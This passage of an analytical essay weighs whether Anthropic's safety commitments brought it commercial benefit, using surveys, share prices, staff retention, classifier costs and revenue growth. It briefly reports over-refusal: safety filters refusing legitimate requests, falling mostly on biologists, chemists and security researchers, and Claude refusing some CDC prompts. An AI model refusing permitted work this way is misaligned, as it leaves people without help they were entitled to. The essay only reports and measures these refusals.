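This is weak evidence that safety principles sell. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic and benefits if buyers believe that safety matters. The wording also combines security with safety. A bank may worry that an AI supplier will leak customer records but have no opinion on whether the supplier would pause training a dangerous model. People answering surveys also like to give reasons that sound responsible. Menlo itself attributed Anthropic's growing market share partly to the quality of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which some customers had adopted when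 it became the best model available.

Its follow-up in mid-2025, a survey of 150 technical leaders, found that only 11% had changed suppliers in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Performance was the main reason for changing suppliers. This result is more believable than the earlier one because an investor in Anthropic had little to gain from finding that buyers care more about performance than safety.

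Buyers can care about safety for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. A company that uses a chatbot to serve customers does not want it to insult them or invent a refund policy. Methods that make a model follow instructions reliably help prevent both these failures and catastrophic ones, so a developer can earn a return on some of its safety research whether or not it publishes a safety framework or customers read it.

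The Pentagon dispute also gave buyers a commercial reason to avoid a company with firm principles. The customers who contacted Anthropic in March asked whether they could safely be associated with it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors who rely on Anthropic's models still face legal risk and disruption.

### Investors and staff

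Researchers usually measure investors' reactions with an *event study*, which compares how a company's share price moved in the days around an announcement with how it would be expected to move given the rest of the market. The method works only if the announcement surprises investors and does not coincide with other news, and AI companies' safety announcements seldom meet both conditions.

Alphabet's shares fell by about 7% the day after Google removed the weapons pledge from its AI principles. But on the same day as the removal, Alphabet had also reported disappointing cloud revenue and plans to spend $75 billion on new equipment and buildings. Those two announcements could easily explain the fall, and no statistical adjustment can separate their effect from that of the blog post about the principles, which was published within hours of them.

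Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest listing to date, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The shares closed that day at $97.17. They were trading at around $88 the next morning, when Michael called the company a supply chain risk on CNBC, but they had already fallen from a peak of $115.10 the day before, and investors had known about the designation since March. Anthropic's principles and its quarrel with the government did not prevent it from raising money, but the listing can't show whether investors would have paid more or less for the same company without them.

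Hiring data are somewhat more favourable. SignalFire, another venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that 80% of the people Anthropic had hired were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way.

This is consistent with Amodei's claim that the company's practices attract recruits, but there are other possible explanations. Anthropic's shares were rising fast, and employees who leave early usually give up some of theirs. A small, fast-growing company also has more vacancies relative to its size, so more people will move to it than from it. Google DeepMind retained almost as many people as Anthropic even though the Future of Life Institute gave it a much lower safety grade. A better test would be to ask people who had offers from two companies which one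 they chose and what each had offered to pay. If many accepted less money to work at the company with the stricter policy, the difference in pay would measure how much the policy was worth to them.

### What safeguards cost

The drawbacks of safeguards are easier to measure than the benefits. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested an early version of the company's weapons filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The filters increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also increased the share of ordinary requests it refused by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A year later, Anthropic reported a new version that added only about 1% to the computing power needed and refused 0.05% of ordinary requests.

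These are the company's own figures, but a fall is plausible. It supports the theory section's suggestion that keeping a promise gets cheaper as staff build the tools for it. It also means a rival adopting such filters now would pay much less than Anthropic first did.

Average refusal rates don't show that false refusals fall mainly on biologists, chemists and security researchers, whose legitimate questions most resemble dangerous ones. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. The Pentagon nevertheless cited the episode as evidence that Claude was unreliable. Although these few refusals would barely change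 an average, they helped the government defend a ban that Anthropic said could cost it billions.

Delays can cost much more than filters. If Anthropic's next model would raise its annual revenue of $65 billion by 20% (an invented figure), a six-week delay would postpone about $1.5 billion in sales (65 × 0.2 × 6/52). The real cost could be lower if customers waited, or higher if they moved to a rival and stayed there. Restricting a release also costs money. Anthropic at first offered Mythos only for defensive security work, and it supported some of that work for its national security customers free of charge. That probably earned it goodwill with the agencies that had just been ordered to stop using its products.

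### Why Anthropic's growth does not show that safety sells

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a source cited by Reuters. *Annualised revenue* is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so the July figure implies about $5.4 billion in one month. This growth alone does not show that customers were rewarding the company most associated with safety.

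But over the same period Anthropic also released several more capable models, and demand for AI that writes software grew rapidly. By February 2026 its programming tool, Claude Code, had annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion, over a sixth of the company's total. In November 2025 Anthropic had also cut the price of Opus, its most capable line of models, by two-thirds, which made it practical for many more tasks. A company with the same models, prices and programming tool but no safety policy might have grown just as fast.

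The timing of Anthropic's revenue growth doesn't support the idea that its stand against the Pentagon drove sales. The company reported annualised revenue of $14 billion on 12 February, two weeks before Trump's order. That implies growth of about 37% a month between the end of December and 12 February. From then until the end of July, growth averaged about 32% a month. The figures are too rounded to establish that growth slowed, but they don't show the acceleration one would expect if the dispute had brought in many paying customers.

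Anthropic also weakened its safety policy in February, dropping its best-known principle, and its growth continued. The year's figures are therefore no better evidence that the company's principles caused its growth than that customers like companies that make fewer promises.

Anthropic published the new policy on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave his ultimatum. If customers left or arrived that week, researchers can't tell from the timing which event they were reacting to.

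An experiment could isolate part of the effect of safety on sales. A company that resells models from several developers could show a random half of its new business customers an independent summary of each developer's safety record, and show the rest only prices and performance. Because the groups are random, a difference in purchases too large to be chance would be due to the summary. If 5% of customers chose the developer with the best safety record without the summary and 6% did with it, the reseller would need about 8,100 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

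This would measure how buyers respond when someone draws their attention to safety, which is what a company hopes to do by publishing. It would miss indirect benefits, such as the policy attracting better engineers, and the cost of angering a government. Researchers could estimate that cost by comparing how spending on Claude changed after February at defence contractors and at similar companies with no military business. Anthropic and the cloud companies that sell its models have the necessary records.
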